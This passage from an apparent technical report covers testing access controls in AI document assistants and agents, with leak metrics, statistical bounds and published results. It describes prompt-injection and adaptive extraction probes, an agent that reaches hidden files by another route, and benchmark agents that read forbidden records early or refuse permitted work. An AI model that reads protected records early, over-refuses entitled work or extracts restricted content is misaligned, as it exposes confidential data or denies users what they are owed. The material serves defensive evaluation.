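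Even in a careful design, adding a forbidden document can slightly change the scores of permitted ones. This can happen because keyword search gives rare words more weight and may measure rarity across the whole collection, including documents the user can't read. Liu's guarantee doesn't cover this effect, and preventing it would require separate statistics for each audience.

A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the contexts are easier to compare than the answers. To compare answers, the tester can run the query several times on each copy and check whether the answers differ more between the copies than between runs on the same copy. Engineers should build both copies from scratch, because deleted vectors can stay in an index.

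### Breaking the filter on purpose

If all 360 denied probes pass, the filter may be sound or the probes may be weak. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two. Engineers add a fault, called a mutant, to a copy of the system and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that kind of fault.

| Deliberate fault | Probe that should detect it |
|---|---|
| Turn off the filter for one role | Plain questions from that role's account |
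| Admit passages with no permission data | A question about a canary whose label the engineers have deleted |
| Stop copying permission changes to the index | A question just after a revocation |
| Skip the check when opening a full document | A follow-up that asks for the whole document |
| Share cached answers between users | A repeat of a question that an allowed account has just asked |

Mutation analysis predates RAG. In *Mutation Analysis of NGAC Policies*, Chen, Dubrovenski and Xu (2021) used it on tests for four access-control policies and found that it could reveal the tests' strengths and weaknesses.

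Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, measured how well ordinary tests detect broken permissions. They studied ten systems in which several AI agents share tools and each agent is barred from some of them. Of the 1,084 faults they planted, 177 let an agent use a forbidden tool in at least one of their tests. Three ordinary sets of tests, modelled on a developer's quick checks, a random sample and a test of task success, caught 56%, 40% and 50% of those 177 faults. Most tasks don't lead an agent to a forbidden tool, so nothing goes wrong when a restriction is removed.

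Probing every forbidden pair of an agent and a tool caught all 177 faults, but this was guaranteed because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only faults that the full set of tests could trigger. The low scores of the ordinary tests are more informative. They are a good reason to probe all 18 denied pairs in the document assistant instead of a sample. If the filter fails for only one pair, only 20 of the 360 denied probes can reveal it.

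Liu combined mutation testing with differential testing. A separate program used the rules to work out which items each query should admit, and Liu compared its results with those of two independently built memory stores. The results agreed in all 94 cases. The tests also caught 71 deliberate faults, though this count is not a detection rate. The faults included leaving out one of the people present and skipping the permission check when the system opened an item by its identifier. Liu ran these tests on an earlier version of the software and ran only a selection of 30 checks on the version used in the main experiment. All 30 passed.

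The main experiment found no forbidden items in 200,000 contexts. The positive control, unrestricted retrieval on the same histories, put forbidden items into 82% of contexts, so the histories contained forbidden items that the search could easily find. But the experiment tested agent memory with simulated conversations, without the old labels, nested groups and several ingestion programs of a company's document index.

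Mutation testing also covers only the faults that engineers think of. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that its checks rejected all 24 planted faults, including five routes around the permission check. It adds that the result doesn't show whether the list of routes matches the system a company has installed.

### Testing a live system

Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks only in an isolated environment. A company should likewise run mutation tests and most probes that carry instructions on an isolated copy that contains canaries but no real secrets, because breaking the filter on the live system would expose real documents to users. But a copy may not have the live system's old labels and group memberships, so the tester should also send plain questions to the live system.

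The repository owners should approve the live test in writing, and the security team should have a list of the test accounts so that it doesn't mistake the probes for an attack. The tester should limit the query rate and use no one else's account. If a probe returns real confidential text, the tester should stop, report it and leave the text out of the test results.

Canaries can also mislead people who are allowed to read them. If the real chief financial officer asks about retention costs, the assistant may include the Larkfield scheme in its answer. The tester should warn these readers and keep the canaries in place only briefly. Saying in the memo that it is a test might change how the model handles it, so that notice should go in the file's properties, as long as the system doesn't pass them to the model.

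After the test, engineers delete the canaries, clear any cached answers and summaries that contain them, and rebuild the index if deleted vectors would otherwise remain. The tester then repeats the 120 positive controls, which should now return no canaries.

Automated tools can do part of this work. Promptfoo's *RAG Document Exfiltration Plugin* generates questions that ask for complete documents or sensitive passages, and grades the assistant's response on criteria such as whether it prevented unauthorised access. One of its examples asks for the full text of a company's dress code. Most employees are allowed to read that, so a full answer is probably correct, but a grader would need to know the account's permissions to judge it. The plugin's documentation describes grading the response, not the context, so the plugin could miss a forbidden passage that the model received but didn't mention.

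A company can use such a tool to produce many wordings of each probe and rerun them after every software change, but the company still has to supply the accounts, the canaries and the table of expected permissions. A fixed list of probes is a reasonable start, because in Gwerder's short tests, attacks that adapted to earlier answers did no better overall than fixed or direct ones.

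## What counts as a leak, and how much does a clean test prove?

Two testers can run the same probe and disagree about whether anything leaked. Suppose they both use the junior analyst's account to ask what the company spends on retaining managers, and the search returns the planted Larkfield memo. One tester counts that as a leak, while the other counts a leak only if the answer repeats the memo's words. They could report very different leak rates for the same system.

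### Five endpoints

The event that a test counts is its endpoint. The table scores four possible outcomes of the analyst's question on five endpoints.

| Endpoint | A late filter removes the memo | The filter fails and the answer gives the total cost, $540,940 | The filter fails and the model says it can't discuss the Larkfield scheme | The filter works, but the page lists "Larkfield memo (no access)" |
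|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search retrieves the memo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The memo enters the context | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The answer copies the memo's wording | No | No | No | No |
| The answer reveals the memo's fact | No | Yes | No | No |
| The analyst learns that the memo or scheme exists | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For a permission check, what reaches the model's context matters most, although retrieving restricted text is itself a fault if the system is supposed to filter during the search. The last three endpoints measure what the analyst could learn, so they are useful for judging the harm.

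How much copying a test finds depends on how long a match must be to count. In experiments on four small models, *Protection Is Not One Event* combined a permission filter with a guard that deletes long matching stretches of text. With both in place, no answer copied 20 tokens in a row, but 14–27% still copied five in a row. A figure such as $14,620 is only a few tokens long, so neither threshold would reliably catch it.

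Leaks of a document's existence are easy to overlook. Burnat, who studied services that add noise to their relevance scores, also tested an attacker who sees only whether a document appears among the results. With weak protection (ε = 16), the attacker had a 59.8% chance of correctly telling an index with the document from one without it when using one account, and an 81.4% chance when combining twenty accounts.

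### Leak rates and false denials

Arceo and Narsing define two leak rates. The cross-tenant leakage rate (CTLR) covers only probes for another tenant's material, and the authorisation violation rate (AVR) covers every call to the system:

$$\text{CTLR}=\frac{\text{cross-tenant probes that return any unauthorised passage}}{\text{all cross-tenant probes}}$$

$$\text{AVR}=\frac{\text{calls that return unauthorised data}}{\text{all calls}}$$

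The false-denial rate measures the opposite error:

$$\text{false-denial rate}=\frac{\text{permitted probes that fail to return the document}}{\text{all permitted probes}}$$

Suppose 9 of the 360 denied probes leak and 6 of the 120 positive controls fail. If each denied repository is treated as another tenant, the CTLR is 9/360 = 2.5%, the AVR is 9/480 = 1.9% and the false-denial rate is 6/120 = 5%. If the tester also counts 9,520 harmless calls, the AVR falls to 0.09%, although the system hasn't changed. A report that gives an AVR should therefore describe the calls included in it. In both leak rates, a leaking probe counts once, whether it returns one forbidden passage or ten.

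A leak rate should always appear beside a false-denial rate. When Arceo and Narsing filtered after the search, the CTLR stayed at zero as the collection grew from 100 to 50,000 passages, but recall, the share of relevant permitted passages that the search returned in its top five, fell from 1.000 to 0.002. Someone who looked only at the leak rate would have missed this drop. Recall fell in exact inverse proportion to the collection's size, so the precise figures probably depend heavily on how the researchers built the test.

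A high retrieval rate doesn't always mean an access violation. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory store shared by several AI agents. Direct requests by identifier returned all 164 records requested, but the tester's key covered the whole tenant by design. The actual fault was that an agent restricted to its own group could fetch a record from another group. The paper scores direct requests separately from semantic search because someone with a record's identifier may be able to fetch it even if no search returns it.

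Rates are also easy to mix up. *Protection Is Not One Event* lists Arceo and Narsing's CTLR without permission checks as 80%, but in their paper that figure is for prompt-injection probes in one configuration. Ordinary cross-tenant probes caused leaks 98–100% of the time.

### What defence studies measure

*Protection Is Not One Event* sorted 118 papers that test defences for RAG systems according to the endpoint each one mainly measures. Two people coded every paper independently, and a third settled disagreements.

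| Main endpoint | Papers |
|---|---|
| Poisoned documents, prompt injection or attribution of sources | 47 |
| Blocking of unauthorised retrieval or answers | 26 |
| Detecting that a system used a particular collection | 18 |
| Protected wording or personal identifiers in answers | 14 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or a change in likelihood | 6 |
| Reconstruction of documents from vectors or other stored data | 7 |

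Only 21 papers (17.8%) chiefly measure disclosure, meaning what appears in answers or what an attacker can reconstruct. This shortage is less of a problem for permission checks, because the 26 papers on blocked access measure something an auditor needs. However, those 26 papers don't measure what an answer reveals once a passage gets through.

The weak attacks are a bigger concern. Only 11 of the papers let the attacker ask repeated questions and adapt them to earlier answers, while 51 allow a single question. The survey also found serious weaknesses in how 72 papers handle statistical uncertainty, mostly because they give one figure with no interval. Given these weaknesses, the improvements reported in 108 of the 118 papers aren't very reassuring.

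The survey's own experiment shows how much a second and third question can help an attacker. It used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, each with three hidden facts. The attacker chose each question after seeing the previous answer, and the copying guard was on throughout. The table gives the share of hidden facts recovered from 40 documents that the search had found.

| Questions allowed | Answers copying 20 tokens | Facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
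|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0% | 48.3% | 31.7% |

A test that stopped after two questions would have made the guard look effective. Without the guard, three questions recovered 60.0% of the facts from Qwen3-8B.

The 48.3% may overstate what leaked from the documents. The attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles and 24.4% of those from scientific papers, and the model may have learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training.

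The experiment also tested faulty permission labels on four models. With correct labels, no forbidden document got through. When 12.5% of the labels were missing and the system failed open, it admitted 12.5% of the forbidden documents, and the models copied long stretches from 9.4–12.5% of them. Failing closed stopped these leaks but made answers to ordinary questions slightly worse.

Wrong labels also admitted 12.5% of the forbidden documents, but the copying rate in that case ranged from 0% to 12.5%, depending on the model. For at least one model, a tester who looked only for long copied passages would have found nothing, even though forbidden documents were reaching the model's context.

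### What zero leaks in 360 probes means

Suppose all 360 denied probes pass. If each probe independently has probability π of leaking, the chance that all n pass is (1 − π)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no events. For 95% confidence, they set the chance equal to 5% and solve for π:

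$$(1-\pi_u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use the 3/n rule when they read reports of zero complications in samples of more than 30 patients.

For 360 independent probes with no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.83%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no leaks. The same formula applies to false denials, so 120 positive controls without a failure give a bound of 2.5%. The shared-memory study found no failures in 28 requests for permitted records, which is compatible with a false-denial rate of up to 10%.

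The bound for the whole test can hide a serious fault in one repository. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety analysis, notes that the 3/n rule also applies to subgroups such as age groups. Each role-repository pair has only 20 probes here, so its own bound is 13.9%. The system could leak on one in eight analyst questions about executive pay and still be within both bounds.

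The upper bound is also not an estimate of the leak rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. For example, a company that treated 13.9% and 0.83% as estimates would conclude that a repository with 20 clean probes leaks 17 times as much as one with 360, even though the bounds differ only because of the amount of testing.

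Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the test result with what people already know about the system, expressed as a prior probability distribution. They caution that priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 360 probes with no leaks, two common priors of this kind give average leak rates of 0.28% and 0.14%.

### The chance of finding a rare fault

The same reasoning gives the chance that a test finds a fault affecting a share π of probes:

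$$P(\text{at least one leak})=1-(1-\pi)^n$$

| Share of probes the fault affects | Chance that 360 independent probes find it | Chance that 90 find it | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 60% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 51% | 16% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 9% | 2,995 |

A clean test is therefore strong evidence against common faults and weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing how likely the result is under two possible leak rates. By this method, 360 clean independent probes are about six times less likely if the leak rate is 1% than if it is 0.5%, but only 1.4 times less likely if it is 0.2% than if it is 0.1%.

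No number of clean probes can prove that the system never gives the model a forbidden passage. Arceo and Narsing's permission checks stopped all 300 cross-tenant probes, but that result alone supports only a leak rate below about 1%. They also claim a guaranteed rate of zero, which depends on reasoning about the design and on assumptions such as correct ownership labels.

These calculations also assume that the tester recognises every leak. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, automatic matching of hidden facts flagged only 51.8% of the answers in which human judges saw some recovery of the source. At that detection rate, the chance that 360 probes reveal a 0.2% fault drops from 51% to about 31%, and the upper bound rises from 0.83% to about 1.6%. A single unique number is probably easier to recognise than the varied facts in that experiment. Checking the context for the canary's identifier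 avoids the problem.

### When 360 probes count as 90

The test uses four wordings for each canary, and they may all succeed or fail together. If the filter blocks the Larkfield memo for the analyst, it will probably block it however the question is phrased. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on calculating uncertainty for language-model tests, treats a group of perfectly correlated questions as one observation. If each canary's four wordings are perfectly correlated, the 360 probes count as only 90 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.83% to 3.3%. For a single pair of a role and a repository, there are only five independent probes, and the bound is 45%.

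Partial agreement falls in between. If each group contains m probes and the correlation within a group is ρ, statisticians approximate the effective number of probes as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the 360 probes are equivalent to about 189 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly 1.6%. Kaur warns that using 189 in the zero-leak formula is only an approximation and recommends modeling the grouping directly.

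A clean test can't reveal ρ, because every probe has the same result. The tester can either assume the worst case, ρ = 1, or estimate ρ from how often the four wordings agreed in runs where engineers deliberately broke the filter. The second approach assumes that an unknown fault would behave like the deliberate one.

Large test sets can have the same weakness. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a 17,942-row evaluation set built from nine sentences. If none of the rows failed, counting every row as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.02% on the failure rate, but counting only the nine sentences would give 28%. Another thousand paraphrases of the Larkfield question would be similarly unhelpful. New canaries with different permissions and file types would add more information.

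A tester who runs each canary question five times should report how many questions produced a leak and how many individual responses contained one. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier language model, which reports 4 harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many individual responses were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

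In an adaptive attack, each question is based on the previous answer, so the questions depend on each other. Kaur therefore counts the whole attack as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred questions. Repeating the trial means starting again without any information from earlier attacks, preferably with a different person.

A single attack can still be good evidence if it reliably finds faults. Suppose it detects a deliberately broken filter 90% of the time and never reports a leak from a sound one. A clean result then cuts the odds that the filter has that kind of fault, rather than being sound, to a tenth of what they were. Without trying the attack on a broken system, the tester has no measured detection rate for judging how much a clean result proves.

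### The queries a bound covers

The 0.83% bound from a clean test applies to queries drawn from the tester's distribution, Q. Users' questions come from another distribution, which Kaur calls P. Leaks could be concentrated in queries that are rare in Q and common in P, so without some link between the two distributions, the test places no limit on the leak rate for users.

Different attacks on the same documents can produce very different results. In the experiment with the copying guard, the share recovered from Qwen3-8B by a single question had a 95% interval of 0% to 7.5%, which was useless for predicting how much three adaptive questions could recover. *Protection Is Not One Event* also cites a filter that blocked extraction prompts in English but leaked information on 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili queries.

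The tester also chose the 360 probes instead of drawing them at random, so the bound is only a rough guide even to similar questions. Sampling topics and phrasing from real queries would bring the test closer to ordinary use, but attackers ask different questions, so ordinary and adversarial probes need separate results. The tester might report that on 1 December, 360 single-question probes in English put no canary in the context, and that the upper bound is 3.3% if each set of four wordings counts as one probe. The report would list follow-up questions and other languages as untested.

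### How often to test

A clean result also goes out of date, because a fault can appear the next day. Suppose rounds of testing take place T days apart and each round has an independent probability p of finding a particular fault. A fault that starts at a random time waits T/2 days on average for the first round. On average it takes 1/p rounds to find, so there are 1/p − 1 further intervals of T days. The mean delay is

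$$\frac{T}{2}+T\left(\frac1p-1\right)=T\left(\frac1p-\frac12\right)$$

If testers run monthly rounds that each have a 51% chance of finding the fault, they take about 43 days to find it. If employees ask 500 comparable questions a day and the fault affects 0.2% of them, the system leaks about once a day, or about 43 times before the testers find the fault. Waiting for someone to review the results adds to the delay.

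Dividing the same number of probes into more frequent rounds helps with some faults much more than others:

| Schedule | Independent probes per round | Mean delay if every probe reveals the fault | Mean delay if 0.2% of probes reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 360 | 15 days | 43 days |
| Every 7.5 days | 90 | 4 days | 42 days |
| Every day | 12 | Half a day | 42 days |

More frequent rounds quickly catch a filter that has stopped working altogether. *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19*, a review of research on infection testing, reports a finding by Larremore and colleagues that frequent tests and fast results mattered more than sensitivity. That finding carries over to faults that most probes would catch, but not to rare faults, for which the total number of probes matters far more than their timing.

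The formula is optimistic if the tester sends the same 360 queries every month. If none of them triggers a fault in January, they probably won't trigger it in February either, so the rounds aren't independent and detection could be delayed indefinitely. The tester should replace some of the queries and canaries, and keep other queries fixed to detect changes.

Tests triggered by changes can find new faults sooner. Suppose an engineer's update introduces the 0.2% fault and the tester runs all 360 probes immediately. The tester has a 51% chance of finding the fault at once. If that round misses it, the monthly tests continue as scheduled. Averaged over both outcomes, the delay falls from 43 days to about 21. A full round after every change is rarely practical in a company whose groups change daily, but many changes affect only some of the probes, and the tester can rerun just those.

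| Change | Probes to run again |
|---|---|
| Connector or ingestion program | All accounts, with new canaries in the repositories it copies |
| Index, embedding model or search settings | All denied probes and positive controls, because the search may now find different passages |
| Language model | Probes with added instructions, scored on the answer as well as the context |
| Groups or roles | Probes from the affected accounts, including questions just after a removal |

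Tests triggered by a change run only if someone knows about the change. A synchronisation job can stall without anyone editing it, and a supplier can update a hosted model or search service without telling its customers. Tests on a fixed schedule cover these cases. The payment-card industry uses both kinds of test for a related problem, isolating networks that hold card data. The PCI Security Standards Council requires service providers that rely on this isolation to test it at least every six months and after any change to the isolation methods.

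Six months would be a long time between test rounds for a document assistant. A fault that appeared without a known change would last three months on average before the next round, even if that round were certain to find it. A company could instead send a dozen plain probes each day to catch a complete failure, rerun the relevant probes after each change, and run the full set every month.

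## What have permission tests found?

In published tests, ordinary code that checks users against correct access labels has let through almost no forbidden material. Language models that judge access themselves have made many more mistakes, both showing people too much and refusing them things they were entitled to see. Most of these results come from researchers testing their own designs on invented data.

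### Three tenants and 300 documents

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested OGX, an open-source platform for running AI agents. They invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and deliberately made the documents' subjects overlap. They ran every test with and without a permission check on the search. They also varied whether the program controlling the search ran on the user's side (the client) or on the company's server.

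For each of the four combinations, the researchers sent 300 questions about the user's own documents and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. They also sent 90 prompt-injection probes, which are meant to make the system break its rules, for example by impersonating someone with a different role.

| Where the controlling program runs | Probes | Leaks without a permission check | Leaks with a permission check |
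|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Cross-tenant | 100% | 0% |
| Client | Injection | 72 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Server | Cross-tenant | 98% | 0% |
| Server | Injection | 56 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The high leak rates without a permission check are unsurprising, because a search engine that ignores permissions should find what the user asks for. They are useful mainly because they show that the tests can detect leaks, which makes the leak rates of zero with a check good evidence that the check worked.

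The injection probes leaked less often than plain questions. The system included the added instructions in its search query, so they may have pulled the search away from the other tenant's documents. With the check on, the wording made no difference, because the check depends on the user's identity and the document's label, which a prompt doesn't change.

### Why the server should run the check

The client and server designs aren't equally safe, although the table shows the same zeros for both. When the client controls the search, it has to choose the search interface that checks permissions. A user who modifies the client can call an unchecked interface instead and get the results in the "without" column. Arceo and Narsing argue this from the design and did not test a modified client. Their argument holds if the server offers an unchecked interface that the client can reach. A tester who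 uses only the normal chat page would find no problem with either design, so the direct calls described earlier are needed to tell them apart.

The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to contact the login service, while the model took three to seven seconds to write an answer. Moving control to the server added about three seconds per answer, and at high load the client-side design handled roughly twice as many queries as the server-side one.

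### What the zero assumes

Arceo and Narsing claim that their design guarantees zero leaks for any set of queries, provided that certain conditions hold:

- **The login service links each user to the right tenant.** The experiment used a simple stand-in that matched fixed tokens to tenants, so it did not test a real company directory.
- **Each document has the correct owner from the start, and the owner never changes.** This suits tenants that never share documents. It fits a company's internal files less well, because owners add and remove readers all the time.
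- **The database applies the filters it receives.** A fault in the database's own filtering could break the guarantee.

The guarantee leaves out some attackers altogether, including an administrator with access to the servers and anyone who infers information from response times.

The three-tenant test could not produce many of the faults described earlier, such as a late revocation or a nested group. In a separate test, the policy code applied its rules correctly in all 48 cases, but this does not show that an ingestion program would attach the right labels.

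### The cost of filtering after the search

Permission checks can improve answers because forbidden passages no longer take up places in the results. In another experiment, Arceo and Narsing used artificial vectors that made different tenants' passages look very similar. Filtering raised the share of relevant passages among the first five results from 0.200 to 0.433.

Filtering too late can have the opposite effect. The fall in recall mentioned earlier occurred on a database that could not apply permissions during the search. Arceo and Narsing's software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed, then removed the forbidden ones. Recall in the top five dropped from 1.000 with 100 passages to 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. The filter still took only about three milliseconds with 50,000 passages, so search speed would not have revealed the problem.

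A simple calculation shows when this is likely to happen. Suppose the search fetches m candidates, the user may read a share s of the collection, and permission is unrelated to relevance. The expected number of permitted candidates is

$$E[\text{permitted candidates}]=m\,s$$

If a search retrieves 25 candidates and the user has access to a third of the collection, about eight of the candidates are permitted, which is more than enough for a top five. If the user has access to only 1%, an average of 0.25 candidates are permitted, and about 78% of searches return nothing. The search would then need 500 candidates to find five permitted passages on average.

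By this reasoning, a larger collection does no harm if the share the user may read stays the same. Results get worse when most of the added documents are ones the user may not read, as would probably be the case for a junior analyst in a large company. Her questions will tend to concern documents she may read, so real results should be better than calculated. Even so, fetching two or three times as many candidates, as OpenFGA recommends, could leave her with very few documents. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, which avoids the problem.

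### Two leaks in a thousand queries

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) propose storing documents, vectors and permissions together in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, instead of spreading them over several systems. In their test with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants, a design that kept vectors and permissions apart leaked on 2 of 1,000 queries, and the combined design leaked on none.

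The researchers ran both designs on PostgreSQL, without a real vector database, and imitated the separate systems by putting the data in separate tables. They then produced the leaks by simulating bugs in the application code that filters the results. The 0.2% therefore depends on how often they made the filter fail, and a company can't use it to estimate how often its own filter would.

The measured leak rate of 0.2% also represents only two queries out of 1,000. If each leak were equally likely to occur in either design, both would occur in a given design a quarter of the time. Finding no leaks in 1,000 independent queries is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% measured for the other design.

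The query that Budigi and Sirigiri print for the combined design is an ordinary search in which the application supplies the condition, in effect "where the tenant is this one and the user is on the permitted list". If a programmer omits that condition, the database returns everyone's documents. Budigi and Sirigiri nevertheless say that a leak is impossible because the database engine enforces the filter, and *Protection Is Not One Event* also describes their result as engine-level row security.

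PostgreSQL has a stronger feature called row-level security. An administrator attaches a rule to the table, and the database applies it to every query from ordinary accounts, even if the programmer forgets the condition. The rule does not apply to superusers or, by default, to the account that owns the table, so an assistant that connects through one of those accounts would bypass it.

A fairer test would have put the same bug into both designs by also removing the tenant condition from the combined query. Row-level security, if enabled, should still limit the results to permitted rows. Otherwise, the combined design would probably leak on every affected query.

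The study is better evidence that filtering inside the database need not be slow. A search limited to one tenant and one category typically took 0.46 milliseconds in the combined design and 1.77 milliseconds in the separate one. The combined design also updates a document and its vector in a single step, so they can't get out of sync. But if the original ACL is in SharePoint, the database's list of permitted users is still a copy and can become outdated.

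### When a language model judges access

The filters described so far compare labels. *ARBITER* instead tested a system in which a language model uses a description of each role to infer whether someone should get an answer. The researchers used 603 descriptions of spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each character class may use only certain spells. For example, a wizard may ask about Fireball, but the system should block a wizard's question about a healing spell. The researchers chose the game because models learn its rules in training, so they could also check whether a model reveals restricted facts without being given any document.

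The model first predicts which roles might ask the question. If the user's role is among them, the system searches for documents and writes an answer, which the model then checks in a similar way. In a company, the model would be guessing what people in a job usually ask. A junior analyst might well ask about bonuses without being allowed to read the executive bonus memo.

The test set had 261 queries that the system should block and 128 that it should allow. The best of four small models, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision P, the share of blocked queries that deserved it, with recall R, the share of queries deserving a block that the system did block:

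$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A simple filter that matched the user's role exactly against each spell's label scored 0.93–0.94, depending on the model that wrote the answers. The two scores look close, but they hide a large difference in the kind of error. The published precision and recall give approximate counts:

$$\text{wrongly allowed}=261(1-R),\qquad \text{wrongly denied}=261R\left(\frac1P-1\right)$$

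For Qwen2.5-14B, P was 0.87 and R was 0.91, so the system wrongly allowed about 23 queries and wrongly denied about 35. Each count could be off by a few because the published figures are rounded.

| Model | Wrongly allowed by the AI filter (of 261) | Wrongly denied by the AI filter (of 128) | Wrongly allowed with the label filter (of 261) | Wrongly denied with the label filter (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
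| Qwen2.5-14B | 23 | 35 | 5 | 32 |
| Phi4-14B | 31 | 37 | 18 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 26 | 59 | 3 | 39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 18 | 81 | 5 | 25 |

With Qwen2.5-14B, the two filters wrongly denied similar numbers of queries, but the AI filter allowed forbidden answers to about one in eleven of the queries it should have blocked, four or five times as many as the other filter. With Llama3.1-8B, the AI filter refused 63% of legitimate queries. F1 is a poor guide to these differences because two-thirds of the test queries should have been blocked, so a system that refused every query would score 0.80.

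The label filter's errors came from the search and the model, not from a failure to match labels. The search sometimes dropped a relevant document because its similarity to the query fell below a fixed threshold. In other cases, the model didn't follow its instructions and answered from its training data, as when a paladin asked about a spell that paladins can't use. That kind of leak should be rarer with private company documents, which are less likely to be in a model's training data.

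### Newer models still read too early

The models in ARBITER are small and old by current standards. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested recent models in 11 configurations. In its 100 tasks, AI agents look up records, make payments or send files for a company. Each task has two versions with different company records, so that the same request is permitted in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, the agent must do the work in the permitted version without causing harm in either.

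The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but they failed in nearly opposite ways. Astra broke a rule in 7.7% of the forbidden versions and refused or put off the work in 31.8% of the permitted ones. Neon refused only 7.3% of the permitted work but opened protected records in 34.3% of the forbidden versions, though it never went on to take a forbidden action.

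In one of the tasks, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent opens the payment policy and the recipient's confidential bank record at the same time, then finds that the company hasn't verified the recipient and correctly refuses to pay. A test that scores only the final answer would pass this agent, even though the agent has already read the record. The equivalent in a document assistant is to retrieve a forbidden passage into the context and then refuse to answer.

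Of the 1,115 violations across all models, 78.3% were reads that came too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by agents that had already found the relevant facts. The models could usually apply a rule once they had looked it up. On 12 separate tasks about restricted records, naming the checks the agent should make raised success from 31–86% to 97–100%. This suggests that good instructions help a great deal, but whoever writes them has to know the right checks in advance. Where those checks are simple, ordinary code could enforce them before the agent reads anything.

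Zhao and Lin selected and revised the tasks partly by how hard they were for models, so the 59.8% is not an estimate for everyday office work. On a separate set of 24 tasks finalized before testing, four models passed 65–93% of the pairs without help. The simulated company systems carried out every call without checking permissions, so the results measure how well the models themselves judged access. Zhao and Lin present this judgement as an addition to technical enforcement, not a replacement for it.

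Other evidence also suggests that inferred permissions are unreliable. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work by Byun and colleagues on filters for confidential company projects. The filters' recall fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name. People often leave it out in conversation, and an attacker could do so deliberately.

A low leak rate can also overstate how well a model protects private facts. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with memory, asked for private facts on behalf of people who should not receive them. It stated no access rule for the individual facts. Of 5,475 responses, 4,202 (77%) did not leak, mostly because the assistant had failed to retain or find the fact. The benchmark also includes 71 questions from people who are allowed to know the answer. These positive controls help to distinguish withholding a fact from failing to retain or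 find it.

### A setting that hides files

Some failures come from a control that was not meant to enforce permissions. Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint setting for sites that too many people can read, keeps a site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot while the company corrects the permissions, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. Microsoft states that the setting "doesn't affect existing permissions on sites", so anyone with access can still open the files. Searches that start inside the site also still work.

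*Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a small test of Restricted Content Discovery by Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov. They turned the setting on for a site with two Word documents, then used an account with full access to both files to search for a distinctive keyword.

| Route | Result |
|---|---|
| SharePoint search across the company or from another site | Not found |
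| Copilot Chat and Copilot Search | Not found |
| Search from inside the site | Found |
| Agent built in Copilot Studio, with the site as a knowledge source | Found |

The agent ran a keyword search and a search by meaning, then tried some variations, but found nothing. Without being told to try another route, it switched to a tool that filters files by metadata and found the document by listing the site's files by modification date. It analysed the file and returned a summary with citations.

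The account was allowed to open the file, so the agent did not bypass any permission. The test exposed a feature that hides files, which a company might mistake for access control. If an HR site is accidentally open to all staff, an administrator might turn on Restricted Content Discovery and assume AI tools can no longer reach the salary files. An agent working for any employee might still find them. Heil treats this as a hypothesis, since Kusenberg and Karafilov did not test a site shared with a large group.

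Their test also did not include an account without access, so it can't show whether the agent respects ACLs. Heil recommends repeating the test as the agent's builder, as an ordinary site member and as someone with no access. The test covered one company's system and two documents, and Heil notes that it is still unclear how a published agent would behave or how the agent obtained the file's contents.

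By August 2026, before the test was published, Microsoft had announced that the setting would also keep people's recently used files out of search and Copilot. The original version let people find these files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) points out that the setting still affects only how people discover files. Microsoft also warns that, for a site with more than 500,000 items, a change to the setting may take over a week to reach search and Copilot.

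### Comparing the results

The tests used such different questions and data that their rates can't be ranked. The table compares the tests by what made the access decision.

| Test | What decided access | Forbidden access | Effect on permitted access |
|---|---|---|---|
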